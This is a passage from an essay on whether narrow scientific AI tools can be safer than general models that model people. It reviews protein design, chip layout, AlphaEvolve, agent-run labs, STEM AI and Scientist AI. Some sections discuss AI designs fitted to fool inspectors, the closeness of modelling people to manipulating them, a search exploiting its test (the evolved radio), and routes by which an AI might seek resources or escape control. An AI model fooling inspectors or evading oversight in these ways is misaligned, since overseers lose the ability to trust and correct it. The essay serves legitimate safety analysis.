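| 6. Make the designs and measure their activity | Person, with laboratory robots | Devising a test that a contaminated sample can't pass |
| 7. Explain the failures and change the plan | Person, or increasingly a general-purpose agent | Almost everything |
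| 8. Improve the best enzyme by repeated mutation and selection | Person, using blind trial and error | Little, once a good test exists |
| 9. Run the enzyme in a factory | Person | Dealing with impure waste, suppliers and regulators |

Narrow tools do the middle of an enzyme design project, after somebody has invented the active site that the tools need as an input. *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, a review of machine learning in this field, describes how early designers imagined the key amino acids around the molecule at the most difficult moment of the reaction, then searched natural proteins for one that could hold this arrangement. RFdiffusion replaced the search, because it can make a new protein to fit, but a chemist still has to come up with the arrangement. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* presents a pipeline that designs enzymes "from scratch", but it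 too starts from a set of amino acids that the user supplies.

Step 5 involves a good deal of judgement. Designers combine several measures into one score, and Zhang and colleagues report that one group described its own choice of weights as "an arbitrary first guess". The tools also fail for some inputs. *Scaffold-Lab*, a comparison of design methods, found that the standard versions of four methods produced no solution for the active site of one artificial enzyme. Someone then has to decide whether to change the site, the settings or the tool.

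Step 7 is the most open-ended. If none of the 200 designs works, the active site may be wrong, the proteins may clump together, or a technician may have used the wrong buffer. Whoever sorts this out has to think about chemistry, software and colleagues, the mixture Barnett and Gillen had in mind when they wrote about obstacles of many kinds.

Narrow tools can therefore do a large and difficult part of a real design project without any dangerous abilities, but people still do the remaining steps, which limits how much time the tools save.

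### Chip layouts

A computer chip contains large blocks, mostly of memory, and their positions affect how much wire the chip needs, how fast it runs and how much power it uses. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in Nature a reinforcement-learning system that places these blocks. Google later named it AlphaChip. The system takes a list of the blocks and their connections, places the blocks on a grid one at a time, and then gets a score based on quick estimates of wire length and crowding. Engineers check the finished layout with slower, more accurate commercial software before the chip goes into production.

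Google said that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts, and it has used the system for several generations of its AI chips. But in 2023 a group that included Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that human experts and commercial software generally did better. The group also found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, was competitive with it. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the original paper left out too much for outsiders to verify its results. Google replied that Kahng's group had not properly tested AlphaChip, because it had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Nature investigated, and in 2024 it published an addendum to the paper instead of withdrawing it.

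Google has built chips with these layouts, so AlphaChip clearly works, but that doesn't show that it beats other methods given the same time and computing power. Whether it does hardly matters for the entanglement claim. If the critics are right, simulated annealing, an even simpler program, can do the job. It makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that improve the score. Either way, the task starts after people have decided what the chip should compute and designed its circuits.

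### Crystals nobody has made

GNoME, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searches for new crystals. It generates candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts the energy of each one. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics then checks the promising candidates. The network trains on the results and makes better predictions in the next round. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases, including about 380,000 that remained stable when compared with one another. Independent laboratories had already made 736 of its structures.

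Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which are unlikely to be used in products.

A related project tried to go further by using a robotic laboratory in Berkeley to make compounds chosen with computer predictions. Its developers reported 41 successes out of 58 attempts. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the robot had not made any new material. They thought about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were mixed more randomly than the predictions assumed.

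GNoME succeeded at predicting whether a calculation would find a crystal stable, a task its designers could score. Finding a useful material has no comparable score. Somebody has to think of a use for the crystal, work out how to make it, and recognise when they have made a different material. The critics' complaint supports the view that open-ended design needs more than a good predictor, but it doesn't show that an AI has to do the additional work.

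### AlphaEvolve and its general-purpose proposer

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's language model Gemini reads some of the best versions so far and suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and keeps the good ones for the next round.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that this process had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and engineers confirmed that the simplified circuit still gave the right answers.

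These are real improvements to working technology, but the ideas come from Gemini, so AlphaEvolve is a general-purpose model working in a closed domain. It is sometimes cited as a narrow system because everything it produces has to pass an automatic test. These tests limit which programs are kept, but they don't remove any of the information about people that Gemini contains.

The breadth may even be useful. When the developers allowed only a smaller language model to make suggestions, the results got worse. But the smaller model differed in size as well as knowledge, so we can't conclude from this whether a model trained only on code and mathematics would do as well. Although AlphaEvolve is good evidence that people can turn some engineering problems into closed domains, it is therefore weak evidence that narrow systems can solve those problems.

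### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

AlphaEvolve's suggestions come from a model with broad knowledge of the world. A much older experiment used a search that had no knowledge to draw on, yet it found a solution outside the limits its designer had in mind. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles per second using ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

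Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in a huge number of ways. An evolutionary algorithm chose the settings. It began with random circuits, scored each one, and made new circuits by combining and randomly altering the best. To test each circuit, the computer set the switches, waited five milliseconds and measured what the real circuit did over the next two, rather than simulating it.

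Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors, so early attempts that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The score for a circuit was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, so it is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. A steady signal at 20,000 cycles per second would earn 80 per cent of the points available for frequency. Below 60 cycles per second, a circuit earned points only for strength, because Layzell didn't want to reward hum from the mains.

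Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also had high scores, but an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory rather than generating a signal themselves. They scored well because the waves were steady enough over two milliseconds.

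A radio receiver needs an aerial, and Layzell had not provided one. The circuits used the board's printed metal tracks as an aerial, connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. When a person's hand came near some of these circuits, their output voltage rose.

Nothing in the search represented a radio wave, a computer or a room. The search kept whatever circuits scored well, and the formula for the score depended only on a circuit's output. A circuit that picked up an oscillation from its surroundings therefore scored as well as one that generated the same signal itself.

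Other circuits in the same experiments depended on their surroundings in stranger ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path for current. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers replaced the transistors in one of the real oscillators with supposedly identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent.

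The radio is a real counterpart to the imaginary chess opening that crashed an opponent's program. A search with no model of the world can produce a physical design that crosses its intended boundary, provided that somebody tests the designs in the world and rewards the results. If human inspectors scored the designs, a blind search could likewise arrive at ones that please the inspectors for bad reasons, even though nothing in the search represents them.

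This is a real but fairly small gap in the case for narrow design tools. Nothing in the search favored radio waves over any other trick, and it couldn't follow the discovery with a second step that made sense only because of the first. It also depended on very quick trials. Each took about eight milliseconds, so the board could test more than 100 circuits per second, whereas enzyme designers test a few hundred proteins in a whole project. Engineers can also catch this kind of trick by testing a design in another room with different equipment, where the radio would probably fail.

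Simulation is a stronger precaution, but it also rules out useful surprises. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated circuit could never have become a radio, because a programmer includes only the influences that seem relevant. When they simulated the successful oscillators, with all the stray electrical effects they expected to find, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

### Agents that run the tools

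Since about 2024, researchers have been giving narrow design tools to general-purpose models. One example is the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in Nature in 2025. They gave copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o roles such as principal investigator, immunologist and critic. The copies held written meetings on an agenda that a human researcher set. Their task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

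The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. They also chose the tools and wrote code to connect them. One tool suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each nanobody would attach to the virus, and an older program estimated how strongly it would bind. The human researcher wrote about 1 per cent of the words in the project's discussions. People then made and tested 92 designs, and two bound to the new variants better than the unmodified nanobodies did while still binding well to the original virus.

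Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a larger test in which two Claude models designed small proteins to bind 15 targets. People chose the targets, wrote a long set of instructions, approved requests for access and kept the computers running. Claude decided where on each target to bind, ran the specialist design and prediction tools through several rounds, and selected the designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

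Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and the models failed completely on only one target. Between 22 and 35 per cent of designs bound, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in typical projects of this kind. Experts normally take days or weeks to coordinate these tools, while each Claude session lasted one or two days. All the proteins came from publicly available tools, so Claude's contribution was skill in using them. In the table above, this corresponds to the judgement in step 5 and some of step 7, which the user of a narrow tool has to supply.

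Adaptyv Bio expects this division of labour to continue, with generalist models planning, specialist models designing and automated laboratories measuring. The results of each round would go back to the planning model, leaving few steps for people to do alone.

### Nine hundred agents and an argument about credit

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports a result from a more open-ended project than the binder project, which had a clear goal. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

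*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, in which around 950 Claude agents worked through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for about 21 hours. One agent planned and did each task, another reviewed it, and agents could add new tasks as they went. They produced 19 reports for people to read. The most interesting one came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

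The announcement started an argument over credit (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his team's work, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times (2026) reprinted. His team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing its results, and had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it for research. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

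Other biologists disputed the word "discovery". One wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (quoted in MIT Technology Review, as summarised by *Media Monitor*, 2026).

No public evidence shows that Claude had seen the Copenhagen team's work in training. The size of Claude's contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic says it gave "only high-level direction", but its technical report also describes a later phase in which people directed the analysis. Even by the company's account, people chose the question and did the experiments. Still, a general-purpose model noticed something unexpected and decided to pursue it, which is part of open-ended research, and no narrow tool in this section did anything like it.

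### What the agents do to the case for narrow tools

RFdiffusion is equally harmless whether a biologist or Claude runs it, but the safety of the whole project depends on which one does. In the protein-binding project, Claude had access to the internet, email and the messaging service Slack, because a human designer would have had them. A system with that access and a good model of people could do many things that a protein-design tool can't. So we can conclude very little from the safety of design tools about the safety of the technology that companies build with them, unless we also know what operates the tools.

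The agents also weaken a practical argument for narrow AI, that people can do the parts that need judgement. People can do those parts, but a general-purpose agent now does some of them faster, so a laboratory that insists on human operators will work somewhat more slowly.

But good tools also let a weaker general-purpose model do valuable work. GPT-4o was far behind the best models of 2026, yet with AlphaFold and two other programs it was good enough for the Virtual Lab. Laura Luebbert, writing on Anthropic's website, describes a simpler case in which agents had to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to be reliable, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent once Luebbert's team gave them a dedicated program for the job. If most of the difficult technical skill comes from tools that contain no information about people, the agent that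 runs them may not need to be superhuman at anything.

That would be a reasonable compromise for projects like protein binding, where the goal is clear and the tools are good. It is less promising for step 7, where the designs have failed and there is no tool for finding out why. The agent's own ability matters most at that step, so a developer who wants better results has a reason to use a stronger agent.

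None of this protects against a person who wants to do harm. A design tool has no intentions, but it can make a skilled user more productive for any purpose, and an agent that runs the tool can make up for some of the skill a user lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that research abilities of this kind are dual-use, and in August 2026 it was withholding protein design from general users of its most capable public model. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but a tool that anyone can download is much harder to restrict. The important safeguards against misuse are therefore often outside the tool, in who gets access and in what laboratories agree to make.

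## Scientific reasoners built without a model of people

When an enzyme project fails, RFdiffusion can't explain why, so laboratories increasingly give that job to a general-purpose model, which also has extensive knowledge of people. A middle option would be a system with broad scientific knowledge that its developers deliberately build without knowledge of people. It could suggest that the enzymes had clumped together or that the test solution was too acidic, and design an experiment to find out which, but it couldn't suggest that a technician had skipped a step at the end of a long shift.

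A scientific reasoner built without a model of people would have much broader abilities than AlphaFold but would still lack most of what it takes to deceive or manipulate people. If somebody built one and it could invent major new technologies, that would be strong evidence against the task-relative version of the entanglement claim.

### Why ignorance might be safer

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI urged AI safety researchers to work on systems of this kind. At the time, almost all practical proposals for safe AI relied on the system learning what people want or approve of.

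Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI has no model of the people checking it. Suppose engineers test an AI on invented cities before a city uses it to design its transit network, and the designs look good. If the AI has no information about what impresses engineers, that is decent evidence that the designs are good. If it has a model of the engineers, some designs may look good only because the AI fitted them to the engineers' judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

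For example, suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and all the good ones look good. If one bad design in ten also looks good by accident, then 91 per cent of the designs that pass inspection are good. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, so that six bad designs in ten look good, the figure falls to 63 per cent.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't completely remove the risk that its designs will fool them. Engineers who reject bad designs and adjust the AI until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people change the system rather than each time it searches for an answer. The evolved circuits that turned into radios show that a search can exploit a test without a model of the person who set it.

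The second argument is that the first very powerful system will probably contain bugs, and a bug seems likely to do more harm in a system that knows a lot about people. A programming error that reverses a puzzle solver's goal produces a program that avoids solving puzzles, but the same error in a system with a detailed model of human preferences could make it work against those preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant also write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", which is a form of the nearness version of the claim.

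Garrabrant later explained this closeness differently. In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, he said his main worry was that an overseer inspecting a system's internal workings would struggle to tell modeling people from manipulating them. He was less worried that a system that models people would spontaneously begin to manipulate them. He thought that with 20 years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about humans to help them from one that does so to manipulate them.

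I find this the best argument for building systems without a model of people, because it gives developers the simple rule of stopping a system if it represents people at all. The argument depends on developers becoming good enough at interpreting neural networks to enforce even that rule.

### What the ignorance would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that a system without a model of people can't guess what a vague request means, so somebody has to turn the request into an exact specification. They also noted that some tasks, such as designing a transit network, are about people, and that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever made them up.

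Shah thought the loss would be severe. In a reply to the post, he measured what an AI knows about the behaviour we want in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. He argued that the most useful systems will have the most bits about what people want, and that a system with that much information already understands people very well. Keeping it ignorant of people would therefore limit its usefulness. He compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

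This argument is convincing for an assistant, whose job is largely to work out what its user means, but less so for a request like "find an enzyme that breaks down polyester at 70 °C", where the person writing the specification has supplied most of the information. A system without a model of people couldn't notice what that person forgot to write, for instance that the enzyme mustn't cost more than the plastic is worth.

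By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant was claiming that an AI might do advanced science without modelling people, that this might be enough to save the world, and that it might be substantially safer. Shah was more pessimistic about all three claims, "but not by much". The larger difference was that Shah thought other approaches were likely to work and Garrabrant didn't.

Shah's main doubt about the first claim was how such a system would learn to reason. He accepted AlphaFold as proof that AI can do some science without modelling people, but he would have bet against doing science in general that way. A system can learn reasoning from humans fairly easily, but without them it would need something like a long evolutionary process. Garrabrant replied that developers could build in some principles of good decision-making, but he agreed that this kind of search carries its own safety risk,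 because the reasoning it finds might be too alien for people to follow.

Shah had thought that how much a system learns about people depends almost entirely on its task, but Garrabrant persuaded him that the type of feedback matters too. If people score only the results, a physics system learns little about them. If they also comment on how it reached each result, it learns what they find clear or suspicious. Shah guessed that such comments might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made up the number. Developers therefore face a tradeoff, because commenting on a system's reasoning is also one of the main ways to keep that reasoning understandable.

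Neither expected the safety to last indefinitely. Shah mostly accepted that the argument held for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but a vastly more capable one might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about the people in it. It is an open question whether a strong reasoner could work out what its developers had withheld.

### STEM AI

A year after Kumar and Garrabrant's post, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a specific proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, judged each proposal by four criteria.

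- Outer alignment: would we like a system that perfectly pursued the objective we trained it on? Hubinger thinks probably not, because the best possible solver of science problems would have reasons to gather resources, and this could bring it into conflict with people.
- Inner alignment: will training produce a system that actually pursues that objective? The hope is that the system never considers anything outside its subjects. But it could stay within them and still create another program that does. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from developing any optimisation process of its own, or making sure that any such process is myopic, meaning that it chooses an answer by a fixed standard and ignores what the answer will lead to.
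- Training competitiveness: could a developer with a reasonable lead afford this kind of training without losing the lead? This depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with problems in areas like language.
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for? It couldn't do many of them, but new medicines or nanotechnology might be worth more than everything it couldn't do.

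The evidence since 2020 on training competitiveness is mixed. AlphaFold still predicts protein structures far better than general-purpose models can without such tools. But general-purpose models overtook AlphaProof in mathematics, the field that should suit STEM AI best. This is only moderate evidence against STEM AI, because nobody has trained a prover with a comparable budget on data that excludes information about people.

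Hubinger has another objection, which applies to none of the other ten proposals. People may want their first advanced AI to help them make the second one safe, but STEM AI can't, because its own safety depends on never thinking about humans or how to align an AI with them. It might design much faster chips, which would make dangerous AI easier to build without making it any safer. He suggests using STEM AI to develop technologies that could help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer. The objection seems a little too strong, since a system that knows nothing about people could still do purely technical safety work, such as proving that a piece of containment software has no bugs.

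An older proposal allows the system to model people slightly more. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many ideas about AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", where a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in simple, approved ways. For example, it might predict that a technician will come back at nine, but not what the technician will think of its latest report. It could still be extremely good with material objects, and so perhaps capable of a pivotal use, while being much less able to manipulate its programmers.

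A simple model of people seems more realistic than total ignorance of them for any system that works in a laboratory, where people come and go. But developers would have to distinguish a simple model of a mind from a detailed one inside a network, which is harder than checking whether the network represents people at all. Yudkowsky still favoured this direction in 2021, when he ranked engineering as a less dangerous domain for a powerful AI than human psychology.

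### Removing goals and keeping people

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be highly intelligent and know a great deal about people, including how they lie. But it would have very limited means to act and no goals, so it would have no reason to lie itself.

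| | Broad knowledge of science | Model of people | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | No |
| STEM AI | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | No, if the design works |
| General-purpose agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least those its user gives it |

The core of Scientist AI, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system.

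The training data separate facts from claims. If an article reports that a drug works, the dataset records only that its authors made that claim on that date. That the drug works is a separate statement, and nobody has observed whether it is true. The Predictor estimates the probability that it is true, based partly on how well it would explain why the authors wrote what they did. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers and picking up their aims.

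The Predictor needs a good model of people to do this well, because how far a claim supports its own truth depends on how often such authors are mistaken and whether they have a reason to exaggerate. Human writing is therefore safer, in theory, to use in a system without goals, but a system without a model of people would have to give up most of that writing.

The designers also want to stop the Predictor from steering events to make its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who could predict a match correctly by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. To avoid rewarding this kind of behavior, training compares the Predictor's answers only with a fixed dataset and ignores what happens after anyone reads them.

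Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, present a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Under their assumptions,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To get *R*, they group the Predictors that training could produce by training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, measured before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

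Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. Both expectations are reasonable, but the result depends on these two numbers, and they don't measure either one in a real network. They also set out requirements for separating facts from claims, but no finished method. Their argument doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

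Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. It resembles the planner that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, which a single typed command could make dangerous. The same method would not turn STEM AI into a manipulator, because STEM AI could not usefully answer questions about people. So Scientist AI could be a good way to make a capable system safe, but it would not count against the entanglement claim, because it would still have at least one of the dangerous abilities.

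To prevent misuse, the designers propose a guardrail in which the Predictor also estimates how likely it is that releasing an answer would cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The guardrail protects the public from the system's users, but not from anyone who controls the software and can remove this check.

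The project is at an early stage. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Until then, no one can tell how good Scientist AI will be at science.

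### Can a system learn science without human text?

STEM AI needs training data that contains no information about people, but people wrote almost everything that explains science. Still, some strong models have learned from measurements or simulations with hardly any human language.

The Arc Institute in California released Evo 2 in 2025, after training it to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can often predict whether a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmful. Researchers also used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo 2's training data include human DNA, which contains no information about what anybody believes.

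ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned from billions of natural proteins and designed a new fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein. But its training data still included human language, in the form of keywords describing what proteins do. In physics, the research group Polymathic AI trained a model, Walrus, on simulations of 19 kinds of fluid-like system, including plasmas and exploding stars.

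Each of these models works only with the kind of data it learned from. Evo 2 can't take in a hypothesis, plan an experiment to test it, or explain why a design failed. Walrus can predict how a fluid will move but can't suggest a use for the prediction. Scientists use language to connect different fields, for instance in a paper that traces a disease to a misshapen protein and the DNA mutation that caused it.

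A model can also predict well without finding the underlying theory. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied different, nonsensical laws for different samples of data, rather than Newton's law of gravity. This was one type of network and one task, but a scientific reasoner would need the general law to handle a problem unlike its training data.

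So there are strong scientific models that learned almost without human text, but there appears to be no broad scientific reasoner that did.

Another option is to train on human text after removing information about people. Experiments with other subjects suggest that this kind of filtering can work. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for fairly small language models. The models remained largely ignorant of it even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and lost little ability in other areas. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model was very poor at predicting their genomes. Other researchers later restored some of this ability by training it on such viruses, so a determined owner can sometimes partly reverse the effects of filtering.

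People would be much harder to filter out than viruses. Most scientific papers contain their authors' names, arguments against rivals, and explanations meant to satisfy a reviewer. An editor could turn "Curie found that radium gives off heat" into "radium gives off heat", but removing the words about people may also remove the reasons for believing the claim. A filter strict enough to remove every trace of people would probably remove many of the best examples of scientific reasoning, because they show people reasoning.

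The most practical source of training data that leaves out people may be another AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a generalist system without goals could write training data for a narrow one, omitting subjects such as persuasion and hacking. The narrow system could then be superhuman in its own field but unable to escape human control by itself. It could also learn to reason from worked examples that don't mention people.

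The student might still pick up some of the teacher's traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model trained on lists of numbers could acquire a preference for owls from the model that generated them. This happened only when the two models had started from the same or nearly the same network, so a developer could largely avoid it by training the student from scratch. A larger drawback is that developers would first need to build a teacher with knowledge about people, and keep it safe, before they could use it to train a student without that knowledge.

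## Why the strongest systems are usually general, and what choosing narrow ones would cost

Suppose a developer builds a working scientific reasoner that has no model of people. Laboratories would still compare it with general-purpose models, which can interpret vague requests, run other software and write up results. According to the practical version of the entanglement claim, most laboratories would choose the general model, so the safer system would make little difference.

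The most competent AI system in mathematics is now a general one, but dedicated systems still lead in chess and protein structure prediction. Michaud and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they write, at the start of their study of narrow AI, that general systems are now the most competent in every domain. Their experiments suggest two reasons why strong systems are often general. A hard skill may be difficult to learn without other skills, and difficult to separate from them afterwards.

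### Why learning more than the task can help

The first experiment uses an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each simple skill is computing the parity of a few fixed positions in the string, and the network has to learn which positions matter. A composite skill is computing the parity of all the positions from several simple skills together. Extra digits at the start of each string indicate which skills to use.

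For example, suppose skill A covers positions 1, 3 and 4 of a six-digit string, and skill B covers positions 2, 5 and 6. In the string 101110, A's digits are 1, 1 and 1, which is an odd number of 1s, so its answer is 1. B's digits are 0, 1 and 0, so its answer is also 1. The composite skill covers all six positions, which contain four 1s, so its answer is 0. A network that already has skills A and B can get that answer more easily by taking the parity of their two answers.

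In the real experiment, the strings had 64 digits, each of four simple skills covered four positions, and the composite skill covered all 16 of those positions. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding 15 of the 16 positions doesn't help either, because when the digits are random, the parity of those 15 predicts the parity of all 16 no better than a coin toss.

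Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple skills and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained on the composite skill alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within that limit.

The successful networks probably computed the simple parities in one layer and combined them in the next. Only 19 of the 40 networks with a single layer between input and output learned the composite skill, and those 19 took much longer.

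If scientific skills build on each other like this, training only on the hardest problems may fail where broader training succeeds. But the extra data that helped in this experiment covered parts of the composite skill itself, so the result is not evidence that a chemistry model needs to learn how people behave. To support the entanglement claim, someone would have to show that a valuable skill includes a model of people as one of its components.

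Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad body of text. AlphaZero didn't need broad data either, perhaps because self-play started it against an opponent as weak as itself, which made the first lessons easy. AlphaProof got easier lessons from the variants that Gemini wrote. A narrow system can therefore have a curriculum drawn entirely from its own subject.

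### Cutting a general model down

Developers could also train a general model and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the network's simple calculating units. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks on two separate composite skills, along with their components, and then trying to keep only one of the two.

Researchers measured how much switching off each neuron affected the wanted skill, then pruned the network by removing the least important neurons first. The wanted skill soon got worse, although a little more training could restore it. In many networks, the same amount of training on the unwanted skill partly restored that too, so pruning had not really removed it. In others, pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

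A penalty on the weights worked better. The researchers trained the networks further on the wanted skill while also keeping this quantity small:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group *g* contains the weights θ<sub>*i*</sub> going into and out of one neuron. If two neurons each have one weight of 1 and the rest are 0, *R* is 2, but if one neuron has both of those weights, *R* is only about 1.4. The penalty therefore tends to concentrate the weights in fewer neurons and reduce the others to zero. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

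The researchers also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs, and with training a small network from scratch. In one test, the networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. In the other, the task was to predict Python code, and the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Pruning gave the best results in both tests for a given network size and amount of data.

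These results are less encouraging for safety than for efficiency. Someone has to build the general model before anyone can prune it. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what the pruned language model could still do besides Python. After retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no clearly separate part for Python. The pruned model may well have kept some information about people.

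Michaud and colleagues end with two possible accounts of general intelligence. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want into a strong narrow system. If its intelligence comes from a single algorithm, that could be much harder. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar question in 2021, and experiments on small networks trained on parity can't show which account is right.

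### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialized AI systems should outperform general ones. Yann LeCun, a co-author, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. The paper states a position and contains no experiments.

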